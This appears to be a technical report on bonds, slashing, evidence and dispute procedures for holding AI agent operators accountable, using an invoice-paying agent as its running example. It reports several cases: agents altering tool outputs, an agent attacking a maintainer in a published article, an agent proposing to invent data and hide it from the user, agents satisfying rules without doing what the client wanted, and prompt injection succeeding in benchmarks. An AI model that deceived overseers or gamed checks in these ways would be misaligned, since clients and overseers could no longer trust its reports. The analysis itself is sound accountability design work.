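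An operator could also pledge compute credits, which are prepaid rights to use a provider's computers. Losing them would hurt an operator that has to buy the same capacity again, but a bakery awarded them would have no use for them except to sell them. If the credits cost $8,500 and sell for 60 percent of that, the bakery gets $5,100, or nothing if the provider forbids transfers.

### One stake behind several promises

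Even a bond held in a sound asset can fail to deter theft if several marketplaces rely on the same money. Suppose the operator works in five marketplaces, has a record worth $4,000 in each, and pledges one $8,500 bond to all five, which saves it $340 a month in lock-up costs. Each marketplace considers only its own clients and judges the bond large enough to deter a $10,000 theft.

The operator then steals $10,000 in every marketplace on the same day and gains $50,000. Assume that an investigation either proves all five thefts or proves none. The expected loss is 0.8 × ($8,500 + $20,000) = $22,800, so the thefts are profitable. If the marketplaces share the bond equally, each robbed client gets $1,700. Deterring the combined theft would take a bond of $42,500, the same as five separate bonds combined.

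A backer can run into the same difficulty. Suppose it holds $100,000 and guarantees bonds of $8,500 for 100 operators, or $850,000 in total. If each operator has an independent 1 percent chance of a claim each month, the backer will almost never face more than the 11 claims it can pay. But if 20 operators use a model with the same flaw and all face claims at once, the backer owes $170,000 and can pay only 59 cents on the dollar.

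Marketplaces can stop anyone from pledging the same money twice by taking exclusive control of it or by sharing a register of pledges. They can also limit how many operators using the same model one backer may guarantee, and ask the backer to hold enough money to cover all of them failing at once.

### Finding out whose money it is

The party named on a bond isn't always the one who loses the money if the bond is seized. An assessor should ask who receives the money when the marketplace releases it, and whether anyone has promised to reimburse the operator after a seizure. If the operator borrowed the bond and the lender has no right to recover the loss from the operator, the assessor should count only V and the operator's own contribution as a deterrent.

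A backer that charges every operator the same premium probably isn't examining the risks. It is also a warning sign if a backer's guarantees grow much faster than its reserves. If a scheme accepts its own token as stake, the assessor can recalculate every bond at a tenth of the token's current price and see which agents could then steal more than their operators would expect to lose.

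## Defining the offence and proving it

Even a bond that comes from the right party and holds its value deters theft only if someone can prove it. The invoice agent's $8,500 bond is large enough when the chance of proof, p, is 0.8. If the marketplace proved only one theft in ten, a thief would expect to lose $1,250, including the value of its record.

A thief loses its bond only if someone notices the theft, someone files a claim, the evidence survives, and the evaluator reaches the right verdict. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the probability p that the thief loses its bond is about 0.81. If clients notice only half of all thefts, p cannot exceed 0.5, however good the evaluator is.

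### From easy proof to no proof

| Offence | Example | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory signed messages | The agent signs two different records of the same payment | The two messages | Someone has to obtain both |
| Breach of a rule that a program can check | A payment goes to an account that is not on the client's list | The payment log and the list | The log has to be complete and true |
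| Wrong output that others can recompute | The agent reports the wrong total for a batch of invoices | A second run of the calculation | The calculation has to give the same result every time |
| Poor work | The agent misses a discount for early payment | An evaluator's opinion | Competent evaluators may disagree |
| Harm to outsiders | The agent leaks a supplier's bank details | Often none | Nobody may file a claim |

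Contradictory signed messages are the easiest to judge. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the invoice agent signs one statement that payment 731 went to a mill and another that it went to a printer, the evaluator doesn't need to find out which is true. A stolen key or a software fault could also produce the contradiction, so the rules should state whether the operator is responsible in those cases.

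*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) distinguishes objective rules, which a program can check (such as a ban on paying a particular account), from subjective rules, which need interpretation (such as a ban on paying people the client dislikes). An objective rule also makes motives irrelevant. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth about $450,000, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Had there been a payment cap, the transfer alone would have been enough to show a breach.

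A designer can often replace a subjective rule with several objective ones. "Pay invoices properly" is too vague for a bond, but a program can check that every payment went to a listed supplier and matched the invoice, and that no invoice number appears twice. An inflated invoice from a friend's company would still pass all three checks if the company is on the list.

Harm to outsiders may never reach an evaluator. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues discuss an agent that published an article attacking a maintainer of the programming library matplotlib who had rejected its code. Their system could have recorded the publication but not decided whether the article was defamatory. The maintainer, who was not the agent's client, also could not have filed a claim, because only people registered for a session can. A marketplace that wants to protect such victims has to accept claims from outsiders, which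 will also bring in more false claims.

### The argument over a bond in ERC-8004

ERC-8004 leaves stakes to outside services, and some developers thought this was a mistake. In the online discussion of the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, one participant objected that nothing deters spam or low-quality agents unless there is money behind their claims. They proposed that agents lock up tokens to show trust in one another, with a minimum that depends on the other agent's reputation. Another participant replied that this would make the standard too restrictive, because developers could choose among many ways to handle stakes and disputes. A third considered staking very important but wanted it in a separate module.

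A later reply in the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' draft made the stronger claim that a light bond with no way to verify work or settle disputes gives too little security for most applications. A scheme's security depends on how its payments, verification, disputes, stakes and reputation work together.

The deterrence condition supports this reply, since the expected loss is zero when p is zero. But the original proposal was also meant to discourage Sybil identities, and the cost of locking up a bond does this to some extent without any verdict.

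Leaving the choice to developers also makes bonds harder to compare. Two agents may both advertise an $8,500 bond, even though one would lose it for a late payment and the other only for fraud. To compare them, a client needs to know which offences forfeit each bond, what evidence counts, who decides and how long the client has to complain.

### Recomputation with a challenge period

If a calculation gives the same result every time, anyone can check it by running it again. Rerunning every job would double the computation, so some schemes accept a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period.

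AgentChain's developers describe such a scheme in the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' draft. The client puts the payment in escrow. A worker locks up collateral and returns the result with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the computer's final state. Anyone can then challenge the result within 24 hours, or up to 48 if the network is congested.

The evaluator can settle a challenge without rerunning the whole computation. Suppose the invoice agent adds up 4,096 invoice lines and gets $61,300, while a challenger gets $60,300. Each side states its running total after every 512 lines. If they agree at line 1,024 but differ at line 1,536, the error is between those lines. They then compare totals every 64 lines within that stretch, then every 8 lines, then every line. After four rounds they disagree about a single addition. The evaluator checks it, and the side that got it wrong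 forfeits its bond. Each round cuts the disputed stretch to an eighth of its length, so 11 rounds are enough for 4 billion steps.

An honest challenger should win under this procedure if the calculation is exact. But this description comes from AgentChain's own developers, and their connection to ERC-8004 was running on a test network, so there is little evidence of how well the system resists determined cheats.

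The scheme also needs people who check results. If rechecking a job costs $2 and a successful challenge earns $1,000, checking pays only when more than one result in 500 is false. If a worker cheats less often than that, nobody may check its work. The marketplace can pay for some checks itself, and participants in the ERC-8004 discussion suggested rechecking a random sample. If the marketplace rechecks 5 percent of jobs, an operator that uses a cheaper model on 50 of them has a 92 percent chance of having at least one of those 50 checked. But a single theft has only a 5 percent chance of being checked, so the bond would have to be $196,000 to deter it.

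Recomputation is much less useful when the work depends on a language model. In the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' draft, one developer objected that the same agent, given the same task on two machines, will almost always take a different path to a different result. If so, a mismatch does not prove an offence. A marketplace can still recompute the parts of an invoice agent's work that have exact answers, such as totals, due dates and searches for duplicates.

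### How Verifiable Agent Insurance works

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues designed Verifiable Agent Insurance for rules that a program can check against a log. Despite the name, the money comes from a reserve that the agent's provider deposits, not from a separate insurer. In the running example, the provider is the operator.

The operator first registers a promise, which consists of a rule, its settings, a fixed payout and a reserve. The invoice agent's promise might be to pay only accounts on the client's list and never more than $5,000 at a time. A smart contract holds the reserve and stores hashes of the rule and its settings, so the operator cannot quietly change them after a client signs up.

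While the agent works, the software around the model keeps an execution trace, which is a record of each tool the agent uses, the inputs and result, and any permission the client gives. The agent's own account would not be reliable enough. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found agents altering what their tools returned in about 7 percent of the transcripts it reviewed.

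Before each action, the software signs a hash of what the agent is about to do and sends it to the client's computer. The action goes ahead only after that computer has stored the hash. After the action, the software signs a hash of the whole trace so far. The trace stays with the operator because it may contain private data, but if the operator alters an entry, it will no longer match a signed hash that the client holds.

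A client who finds a breach files a claim and posts a challenge bond. The smart contract sets aside the payout, and the operator has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier. The verifier compares the trace with the stored hashes and runs the rule on it. If there was a breach, the client receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the payout returns to the reserve and the operator receives the client's bond. The client wins automatically if the operator sends nothing or sends a trace that doesn't match the hashes. If there is no verdict after ten days, the client can withdraw the claim and recover the bond.

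The deterrent depends on the payout, not the size of the reserve. If the operator keeps $8,500 in reserve but sets the payout at $1,000, it loses $1,000 and its record after one proved theft. At a p of 0.8, the expected loss is only $4,000. The prototype lets the provider choose both amounts.

An operator could also empty its reserve before stealing from clients, by breaking the promise in sessions with itself and claiming the payouts. Clients can check the reserve on the blockchain before they start, but it may be gone by the time they claim. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that emptying the reserve this way is public and the provider loses its reputation, so it works only once. That limit doesn't protect clients from an operator that plans to steal once and leave.

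### How many breaches the system detected

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the system on recorded runs from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads. τ³-bench covers customer service for airlines and shops, and ClawsBench covers office work. The researchers also tried versions of the last two that recorded more information, for instance by giving the τ³-bench agent a tool for requesting permission.

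| Benchmark | Runs with a breach | Detected with the original records | Detected with fuller records | False alarms with fuller records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | Not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 38% | 38% | 5 of 51 |
| All three | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 |

The totals for fuller records use AgentDojo's original results. The τ³-bench agents often got permission in ordinary conversation, which the program could not interpret. Recording the permission as data more than tripled the detection rate.

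If the invoice agent's thefts were proved at these rates, the smallest sufficient bond would be about $8,500 at 79.8 percent, $11,700 at 63.6 percent and $51,600 at 18 percent. But real thefts could be harder to detect. Most of the breaches came from AgentDojo, where simple lists of permitted recipients catch many attacks, and one promise banned the exact phishing link that the attack used. For the other two benchmarks, a majority vote of three language models determined which runs contained a breach. The vote matched the human reviewers' verdict in 27 of 30 sampled runs on τ³-bench and 24 of 30 on ClawsBench, so some apparent misses may be labelling errors.

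The system also assumes that the provider installs the recording software faithfully, so it is better suited to an agent's mistakes than to an operator's fraud. Even with faithful installation, if the agent runs a general computer command, the trace contains the command but not everything the command did.

Recording an action with signed hashes takes less than 80 milliseconds, and network fees are less than a cent per session. *Recourse*, a similar system that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite, also requires providers to specify how to repair damage, which takes separate work for each tool.

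### Escrow with a single evaluator

A program that checks a trace can't determine whether a report is good. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) leaves that judgment to an evaluator whom the client names when creating the job. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, and the evaluator's verdict either releases the payment from escrow or refunds the client. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can get a refund even if the provider has delivered.

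A client may name itself as the evaluator, which lets it take a finished report and refuse to pay. A paid evaluator has an incentive to approve poor work, because in the sample code it receives a fee only when it approves. With a 2 percent fee on a $100 job, it earns $2 for approving and nothing for rejecting. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can decide however it likes and that the standard has no way to resolve disputes. They recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs.

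The core standard doesn't require a deposit from the provider, but developers can add one through a hook, an optional contract that runs before and after most steps. If a rejection also forfeits the invoice agent's bond, however, the evaluator controls $8,500 as well as the $100 service charge. The hook would also need its own procedure for expired jobs, because the standard doesn't run hooks when refunding those jobs, so that nobody can block the refunds.

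One example in the draft resembles the invoice agent. A client provides money to be converted into another currency, and a hook passes it to the provider when the job starts. The provider must deposit the converted money before it can submit the work. If the provider never submits, the client's refund covers only the service charge. If the evaluator rejects the work, the converted money goes back to the provider. A client that had handed over $10,000 would need a bond or a lawsuit to recover that money.

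### Panels of staked voters

For work that calls for judgment, a scheme can use a panel instead of a single evaluator. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes panels that check the reasoning of AI systems. The scheme picks voters at random, favoring those with larger stakes. Each voter submits a hash of its vote and reveals the vote only after the others have committed to theirs. The work passes if voters with at least 66 percent of the panel's stake approve it.

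Voters can lose money too. Each human voter has a reputation, r, between 0 and 1. A voter who disagrees with the panel's verdict pays a penalty with probability

slashing probability = pmin + (pmax − pmin)(1 − r),

where pmin applies to a voter with a perfect reputation and pmax to one with none. If pmin is 0.1, pmax is 0.9 and r is 0.75, the probability is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3.

The formula penalizes voters for disagreeing with the panel, even when they are right. Suppose the invoice agent has paid an inflated invoice. Four voters see a familiar supplier and approve, while the fifth compares the price with earlier invoices and votes against. In an example by Huang and colleagues, agreeing with the panel earns 6 and a penalty takes away 8. The four careless voters would each earn 6, and the fifth would lose 2.4 on average. Its reputation would also fall from 0.75 to 0.675, giving its next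 dissent a 36 percent chance of a penalty.

A voter therefore does best by predicting how the others will vote and voting the same way. If the careful voter thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the panel will reject the invoice, an honest vote to reject earns it 0.96 on average, while a vote to approve earns 2.64. Keeping the votes secret until the end stops voters from copying each other, but they can still guess how the others will vote.

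Huang and colleagues prove that honest voters make a profit and dishonest ones lose money if honest voters are usually on the winning side and make mistakes independently. If a dishonest group has enough stake to decide the verdict, the penalties fall on honest voters instead. Voters that all run on the same AI model may also miss the same forgery.

The voting threshold causes another problem. Huang and colleagues consider a panel of five people, each with a 10 percent chance of being malicious, in which honest voters are wrong 30 percent of the time. They calculate an 84.7 percent chance that at least four vote correctly, but their formula gives about 39 percent. Each vote has a 63 percent chance of being correct (0.9 × 0.7). Because this is below the required 66 percent, a very large panel would almost never reach the threshold. A simple majority of the same five would be right about 73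 percent of the time.

For data labelling, Huang and colleagues suggest including some items with known answers. A marketplace could do the same with old disputes and judge voters on those. It could then penalise only voters who take bribes or fail to reveal their votes, and not honest dissenters.

### Missed offences and wrongful losses

A missed offence lowers p, so every operator has to post a larger bond. The risk of a wrongful loss is like a tax on honest operators. A 1 percent yearly chance of losing $8,500 costs an operator $85 a year on average, or $125 if it would also lose its $4,000 record.

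Stricter evaluators catch more thieves but also convict more honest operators. If a cautious evaluator proves 70 percent of thefts and wrongly convicts 0.1 percent of honest operators each year, the bond must be about $10,300, and an honest operator pays about $1,250 a year in lock-up cost and expected wrongful losses. If a stricter evaluator proves 90 percent of thefts but wrongly convicts 2 percent of honest operators each year, the bond falls to about $7,100 and the yearly cost to about $1,080. The stricter evaluator remains cheaper for honest operators unless it wrongly convicts more than about 3.6 percent of them a year. An appeal to a second evaluator before any money moves can reduce wrongful losses, but it takes time and gives a guilty operator another chance to escape.

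### False claims and bonds for challengers

A client can extort money by threatening to file a false claim. Suppose a client demands $500 from the invoice agent's operator, and a false claim has a 7.4 percent chance of succeeding, which was the overall false-alarm rate in the tests of Verifiable Agent Insurance. Fighting the claim would cost the operator $925 on average, counting both its bond and its record, so it may prefer to pay the $500.

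A challenge bond makes a threat to file a false claim less credible. If a successful claim pays $8,500, a false one brings in $629 on average. With a challenge bond of $680, the client's expected loss on the bond would be slightly more than that gain. A client that had been robbed would still have good reason to file, as long as it could afford the bond. After losing $10,000, a bakery might not have $680 to spare, so the marketplace could waive the bond for clients with a long history of honest dealing. Verifiable Agent Insurance requires only that the bond be greater than zero.

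Challenge bonds are less effective against clients who know how to trigger a false alarm. In one AgentDojo run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to the user's wife and supplied her address. The system reported a breach because the address was not on its list of permitted recipients. A dishonest client could similarly name a new supplier in a chat message, wait for the invoice agent to pay, and then file a claim.

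A client could also trick the agent into a real breach, for example with hidden instructions. Such instructions succeeded 266 times against one model tested on AgentDojo and 161 times against another. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues would pay the client even if the client had written the instructions, because they think an agent should keep its promises regardless. Such payments give operators a reason to fix weak software, but they also reward clients for attacking it. Limiting compensation to the client's proved loss would remove most of that reward.

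The rules also have to cover what happens if nobody responds. A contributor to the discussion of De Rossi and colleagues' draft proposed that anyone could report an agent by posting a small bond. The accused could contest the report with a bond of its own, and an outside arbitrator would award both bonds to the winner. An uncontested report would stand, and the reporter would get its money back. With $5,000, an attacker could file a hundred reports at $50 each, and a small operator would need another $5,000 to contest them all. In AgentChain, by contrast, a result stands if nobody challenges it. That protects the worker, but the client loses out if nobody checks the result in time.

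### Bribing the evaluator

The invoice agent's operator would pay up to $12,500 to avoid losing its bond and record, while an evaluator may earn only a few dollars per case. A panel may not be much harder to corrupt. AgentBond, a two-person project on a test network, lets two of three reviewers decide a dispute. If conviction takes four votes out of five, the operator needs to bribe only two voters and can offer each up to $6,250.

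A commenter in the *ERC-8183* discussion suggests making evaluators post stakes and wait before they can take cases. The system would assign evaluators at random, weighted by stake, so that clients couldn't choose them. The stake deters bribery only if the expected loss from taking a bribe exceeds the bribe. If the marketplace catches a quarter of bribed evaluators, the stake must be more than $25,000 to deter a $6,250 bribe. That is about three times the bond it protects, although one stake can cover many cases if the evaluator handles them one at a time. Random assignment also gives the operator less time to find out whom to bribe, but weighting by stake can give a few wealthy evaluators most of the cases.

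### Agents that satisfy the test instead of the client

An agent can avoid a penalty without doing what the client wanted. If the limit is $5,000 per payment, the invoice agent can split a $9,000 invoice into two payments. One promise in the ClawsBench tests required the agent to read a document before sharing it, and an agent could comply by opening the file and ignoring its contents. If the rule requires the client's permission, the agent could ask so often that the client starts approving everything without looking.

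Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues did not test for this, since their agents had no bond to protect. But some agents have tried to mislead the people checking their work. In one case the paper cites, OpenAI saw an agent in training write a summary that proposed inventing missing data and hiding this from the user.

Operators need to know in advance what can cost them their bond, so keeping the rules secret would be unfair. The marketplace can vary its checks instead. For example, it might call a few suppliers each month, ask whether they received the right amount on time, and compare their answers with the agent's trace.

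### Signs that the test is not working

A marketplace that has never imposed a penalty can test its procedure with planted offences. It could run agents that divert 20 small payments from test accounts and count how many its evaluators prove. If they prove 16, the best estimate of p is 0.8. But with only 20 tests, the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.56, which would require a bond of about $13,900.

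An assessor should be concerned if one evaluator decides nearly every case, particularly if its fee depends on the verdict or it always works for the same client. A second evaluator can review a sample of its cases without seeing the original decisions. Unanimous votes in difficult cases may mean that panel members are guessing how the others will vote. If most penalties follow from missing traces or missed deadlines, the scheme may be punishing unreliable computers more than misconduct.

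Repeated claims by one client may point to extortion. If the operator funds the claimants, it may be emptying its own reserve. A cluster of payments just below the limit suggests that the agent is splitting invoices. An assessor should also check whether clients are complaining more often even though the program finds no breaches.

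## Setting the lock-up period and deciding where forfeited money goes

A marketplace cannot take a thief's bond if it returned the money before anyone proved the theft. The chance of proof, p, therefore depends partly on the unbonding period, the wait between asking for a stake back and receiving it.

Invoice theft can take months to discover. The agent diverts a payment owed to a mill, and the mill sends a reminder after 30 days and another after 60. The bakery first assumes its bank is slow, then questions the operator, and finally files a claim. Suppose the marketplace can eventually prove 80 percent of thefts, but the operator can withdraw its bond before half of those are discovered. Then p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the smallest sufficient bond rises from $8,500 to $21,000.

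This assumes that a late verdict does the operator no harm. If the verdict still destroys a record the operator wanted to keep, a $17,000 bond is enough. An operator that is leaving anyway has no future business to lose, so its required bond doubles from $12,500 to $25,000.

### A longer wait or a larger bond

Suppose a 30-day wait catches half of the provable thefts, a 60-day wait catches three quarters, and a 90-day wait catches all of them. If locking up the deposit costs 1 percent a month, an operator that works for two years and then leaves would face these costs.

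| Wait after the last job | p | Smallest sufficient bond | Lock-up cost per month | Total, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.4 | $21,000 | $210 | $5,250 |
| 60 days | 0.6 | about $12,700 | $127 | about $3,300 |
| 90 days | 0.8 | $8,500 | $85 | about $2,300 |

The longer wait is cheaper because the operator pays for it only once, when it leaves, but pays for a larger bond every month it works. With these figures, the 90-day wait costs less than the 30-day wait for any operator that works longer than about eleven days.

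A longer wait loses this advantage once few thefts remain to be found. If a 180-day wait raised p only to 0.82, the bond could fall to about $8,200, but the operator would have to work for about six and a half years before the saving from the smaller bond offset the extra three months of waiting.

An inflated invoice can take even longer to discover, because the bakery may not notice it until its accountant goes through the year's books. Holding the full $8,500 for a year after the last job would cost the operator $1,020. Padding an invoice usually brings in less than diverting one, so the marketplace could return most of the bond after 90 days and keep a smaller part until the bakery closes its accounts.

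### Fixed waiting periods in practice

The agent has to stop taking jobs when its operator asks for the bond back. Otherwise, with a 90-day lock-up, the operator can ask on day 1, keep the agent working, steal on day 89 and collect the bond on day 90.

In Verifiable Agent Insurance, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues set the wait at 30 days. To get its reserve back, a provider first retires the promise, which then covers no new sessions. Clients can file claims until 30 days after their session ends or 30 days after the retirement, whichever comes first. If a session is still open at retirement, a breach 29 days later leaves the client one day to file. For the invoice agent, a 30-day wait would mean the $21,000 bond.

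Ethereum's validators confirm transactions and stake the network's currency, ether (ETH). How long a validator must wait to leave depends on how many others are leaving. Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, validators with a combined stake of at most 256 ETH can leave per epoch of about 6.4 minutes, or about 57,600 ETH a day. If validators holding a million ETH ask to leave at once, the last of them waits more than 17 days, followed by a fixed delay. If a validator commits a slashable offence, the network locks its remaining stake for at least 8,192 epochs, or about 36 days. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), the next major upgrade still had no date for the main network in late November 2026.

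This kind of queue slows a mass departure, but a lone thief can leave quickly when nobody else is waiting. That is less dangerous on Ethereum, where an offence means signing contradictory messages, which others can detect at once. A marketplace for invoice agents needs a minimum wait that does not depend on the queue.

### Rolling reserves and release by age

Card processors often hold a rolling reserve against merchants. The processor keeps back part of each payment and releases it after a set time, so money from recent sales is available if customers demand refunds.

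If the marketplace holds back 10 percent of the invoice agent's fees for 90 days, and the agent does 50 jobs a month at $100 each, the reserve levels off at $1,500. Reaching $8,500 would require holding back about 57 percent of every fee. A rolling reserve suits a shop whose customers can lose little more than they paid, but the bakery hands over $10,000 on a job that it pays $100 for.

A reserve can still help a newcomer build up a bond. If the marketplace holds back $1,000 a month and releases none of it, the newcomer has $8,500 in reserve after eight and a half months. Until then, the marketplace has to limit the sums the agent handles. If the reserve is $2,500 and the agent's record has no value yet, the agent should hold no more than 0.8 × $2,500 = $2,000.

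The marketplace could also return part of a bond as the record ages. A newcomer would post $12,500 and get $4,000 back after a year and a half, when its record is worth that much. This would save the operator $40 a month, and a thief that restarted under a new identity would have to post the larger bond again. But an operator that planned from the start to steal once would wait for its refund and then steal, since it never valued the record.

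Ethereum also ties release to age, requiring validators to serve a minimum period before they may leave, but for a different reason. *Part 3* of eth2book, a technical guide to the network, attributes the rule to the need for stable committees.

### Freezing a bond while a claim is open

Under any of these rules, an operator could try to delay a case until its bond is released. A marketplace can prevent this by freezing the bond while a claim is open. In the system of Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a provider that has retired a promise cannot withdraw its reserve until open claims are closed, and a claim filed before the deadline remains valid after it.

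*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes Recourse, a system in which the bond pays only for harm that remains after the operator's planned repair. If proof of the repair does not arrive on time, the contract freezes the bond and the case goes to arbitration or a default rule.

An agent can keep working during a claim if its bond covers every open exposure plus the largest possible payout on the next job. If the invoice agent had an $8,500 bond and an open claim for the full amount, its operator would have to add $8,500 before taking a job with the same maximum payout. Recourse excludes irreversible transfers, so it would not cover a theft by the invoice agent, but a marketplace could apply the same coverage rule to its own bonds.

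Rivals can also use a freeze to harm an operator by filing a false claim. A claim that only delays the return of an $8,500 bond costs the operator $85 a month, while one that stops the agent from working costs at least $250 a month. A challenge bond of $680, paid to the operator when a claim fails, covers eight months of delay but less than three months of lost work. The marketplace therefore needs a deadline for verdicts as well as for claims.

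### Taking all or part of the bond

If every offence forfeits the whole bond, a small mistake can remove an operator's reason not to steal. Suppose the invoice agent pays a $400 bill twice, and its operator notices before the client does. The operator now expects to lose its bond and record. If one investigation would uncover both offences, stealing $10,000 from the next client adds nothing to the penalty.

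A graded schedule of penalties leaves the operator with something to lose after a minor mistake. The marketplace might charge the operator the client's loss plus $200 for a duplicate payment, and take the whole bond for diverting funds. It could waive the $200 if the operator reports the mistake and repays the client before anyone complains, which would give honest operators a reason to own up.

But a thief may disguise a diversion as a mistake. If a thief sends $10,000 to a friend, calls it an accident, and faces an 80 percent chance of having to repay that sum plus $200, the expected penalty is $8,160, which is less than the amount taken. The lower penalty should therefore apply only when the money went to a genuine supplier and the operator did not benefit.

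When penalties are set as a percentage of the bond, an operator with a large bond also loses more than one with a small bond for the same clerical error. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) raised this concern about large validators and proposed making Ethereum's initial penalty either a fixed amount or one that grows more slowly than the stake. For invoice agents, the client's loss is a better basis for minor penalties than the size of the bond.

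### Ethereum's correlation penalty

Ethereum increases its penalties with the number of validators that commit offences at around the same time. Under the Electra rules, an offending validator first loses 1/4,096 of its stake, which is about 0.008 ETH for the usual stake of 32 ETH. Kiln, a company that runs validators, describes the current rules as more lenient toward operators' errors that do not threaten the network.

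About 18 days later comes a second deduction, the correlation penalty. eth2book's *Part 2* gives the formula as

correlation penalty = min(B, 3SB/T).

Here B is the validator's own stake, T is all active stake on the network, and S (in this formula only) is the stake of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after the offence. The multiplier of 3 dates from Ethereum's Bellatrix upgrade and still applies.

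| Share of all stake slashed in the 36 days | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.1 ETH |
| 1% | about 1 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

A penalty that depends on who else fails requires the network to hold an offender's stake after the conviction, until it can see the other failures. The penalty also works against an owner that spreads its money over many identities. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* explains that a single large owner is likely to repeat its mistakes across all the identities it controls.

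Ethereum's formula would barely punish a lone thief in the invoice market. If 1,000 operators had each posted $8,500 and one stole $10,000, the thief would lose about $2 at first and $25.50 later. Conflicting messages from one validator do little harm to Ethereum, but the bakery loses $10,000 whether or not anyone else steals that month. A thief should therefore lose the whole bond, and a correlation penalty makes sense only for mistakes.

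### Whether the rule is fair to operators with the same model

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 operators use the same AI model, and an update makes their agents accept forged invoices. Under Ethereum's multiplier, each of the 200 operators would lose 60 percent of its bond, or $5,100. If only one agent made the mistake, its operator would lose about $28.

Ethereum's developers have argued over a similar case in the discussion of *Supporting decentralized staking*. One side objects that honest validators should not pay for a correlation they did not choose. The other side replies that they do choose it, because anyone can run software that few others use, or several programs at once. Another participant doubts that such penalties work, since heavy losses for validators that fail together have done little to diversify the software.

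The reply is weaker for invoice agents. An operator usually chooses a model for its accuracy, may not know how many competitors use it, and cannot repair it. The rule could also push operators toward worse models. Suppose the popular model has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault each year, and a model that only 20 operators use has a 2 percent chance. The expected correlation penalty is $51 a year with the popular model and about $10 with the rare one, even though the rare one is twice as likely to fail a client.

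That trade is worthwhile only if simultaneous failures do additional harm, for instance by bankrupting the insurer that covers all 200 operators. Even then, the operators should know the risk in advance. The marketplace could publish each model's share of the market and charge the higher penalty only to those who keep using a model after a warning. It could also limit the increase. For validators that go offline, *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposes a penalty that grows as offline stake rises above its recent average, up to a cap.

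### An operator that reports itself

Who receives a forfeited bond also affects how much the offender loses. Suppose the marketplace pays 80 percent of the bond to whoever proves an offence. On Friday, the operator diverts the bakery's $10,000. On Saturday, a friend of the operator submits the payment log as evidence. The evaluator correctly finds the operator guilty. The friend receives $6,800 and gives it to the operator, who therefore loses only 20 percent of the bond.

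The operator stole $10,000 and lost $1,700 of its bond and a record worth $4,000, so it is $4,300 better off than before the theft. By the time the bakery complains a month later, the bond is gone. If the operator had waited for the bakery to act, it would have expected to lose as much as it stole.

With the $8,500 bond, reporting oneself immediately is profitable if the reward is more than about 29 percent. With a smaller reward, the operator can wait and send in the friend only when the bakery starts asking questions. If the friend always files first and receives a share r of the bond, the condition for an adequate bond becomes

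S ≥ (G/p − V)/(1 − r).

A 10 percent reward raises the smallest sufficient bond from $8,500 to about $9,440, and an 80 percent reward raises it to $42,500.

On Ethereum, the reporter's reward equals the initial penalty, 1/4,096 of the offender's stake, and goes to the validator whose block includes the report. An owner that used one of its validators to report another would recover the initial penalty, but not the later correlation and inactivity penalties. According to eth2book, doing this has no clear advantage. The owner also does not gain a client's $10,000 from the validator's offence.

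### Who should receive the money

| Recipient | Who gains from a false claim | How a guilty operator can get money back |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | A dishonest client | A sham client claims the bond before the real victim does |
| The reporter | Anyone who can mislead the evaluator | An accomplice reports the offence |
| An insurance pool | Those who pay into the pool, or its owner | Sham clients claim from the pool, perhaps for more than the forfeited bond |
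| Nobody | A rival or an extortionist | It cannot, unless it profits in some other way |

The victim is the person most likely to notice a theft, and paying them gives them a reason to report it. Bindschaedler and colleagues injected failures into a database and found that bonds reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service with the same payout rule did equally well, so the benefit came from the payments and did not require a blockchain. The tests did not measure how often real clients would lie.

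Limiting compensation to the proved loss limits what honest clients can claim, but it does not stop a sham client, because the operator can move its own $10,000 in a circle and call it stolen. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues pay claims in the order they are filed, which protects claims filed before a sham claim but not those filed after it. The Recourse rule offers better protection because it requires the bond to cover every open job at once, so a sham client can take only the money set aside for its own job.

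Rewards for outside reporters help when victims are slow to report or unaware of the harm. But Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* warns that large rewards encourage false reports and spam. This risk is greater for invoice agents, since an evaluator can misread a payment log more easily than two contradictory signatures. Another person can also copy a report and claim the reward. According to eth2book, this is why Ethereum does not pay a separate reward to whoever finds the evidence. A marketplace could instead let reporters register a hash of their evidence before they reveal it.

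An insurance pool can compensate clients whose losses exceed one operator's bond, but this also lets a dishonest operator collect more than it forfeits. An operator that forfeits $8,500 could have three sham clients claim $8,500 each, for a gain of $17,000. The pool therefore needs a limit on the total it pays for claims against any one operator. It also needs an independent evaluator, as in the Agentic Risk Standard of Hua, Peng and colleagues, because a pool that decides its own cases can profit by taking bonds and refusing claims.

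Destroying the forfeited money removes most of the profit from false claims and self-reporting. But it leaves the bakery $10,000 poorer and without a financial reason to file a claim. If only half as many victims filed claims, the bond would again have to rise to $21,000. If the bond were held in a stablecoin, destroying the tokens would also enrich the issuer, which would no longer have to redeem them.

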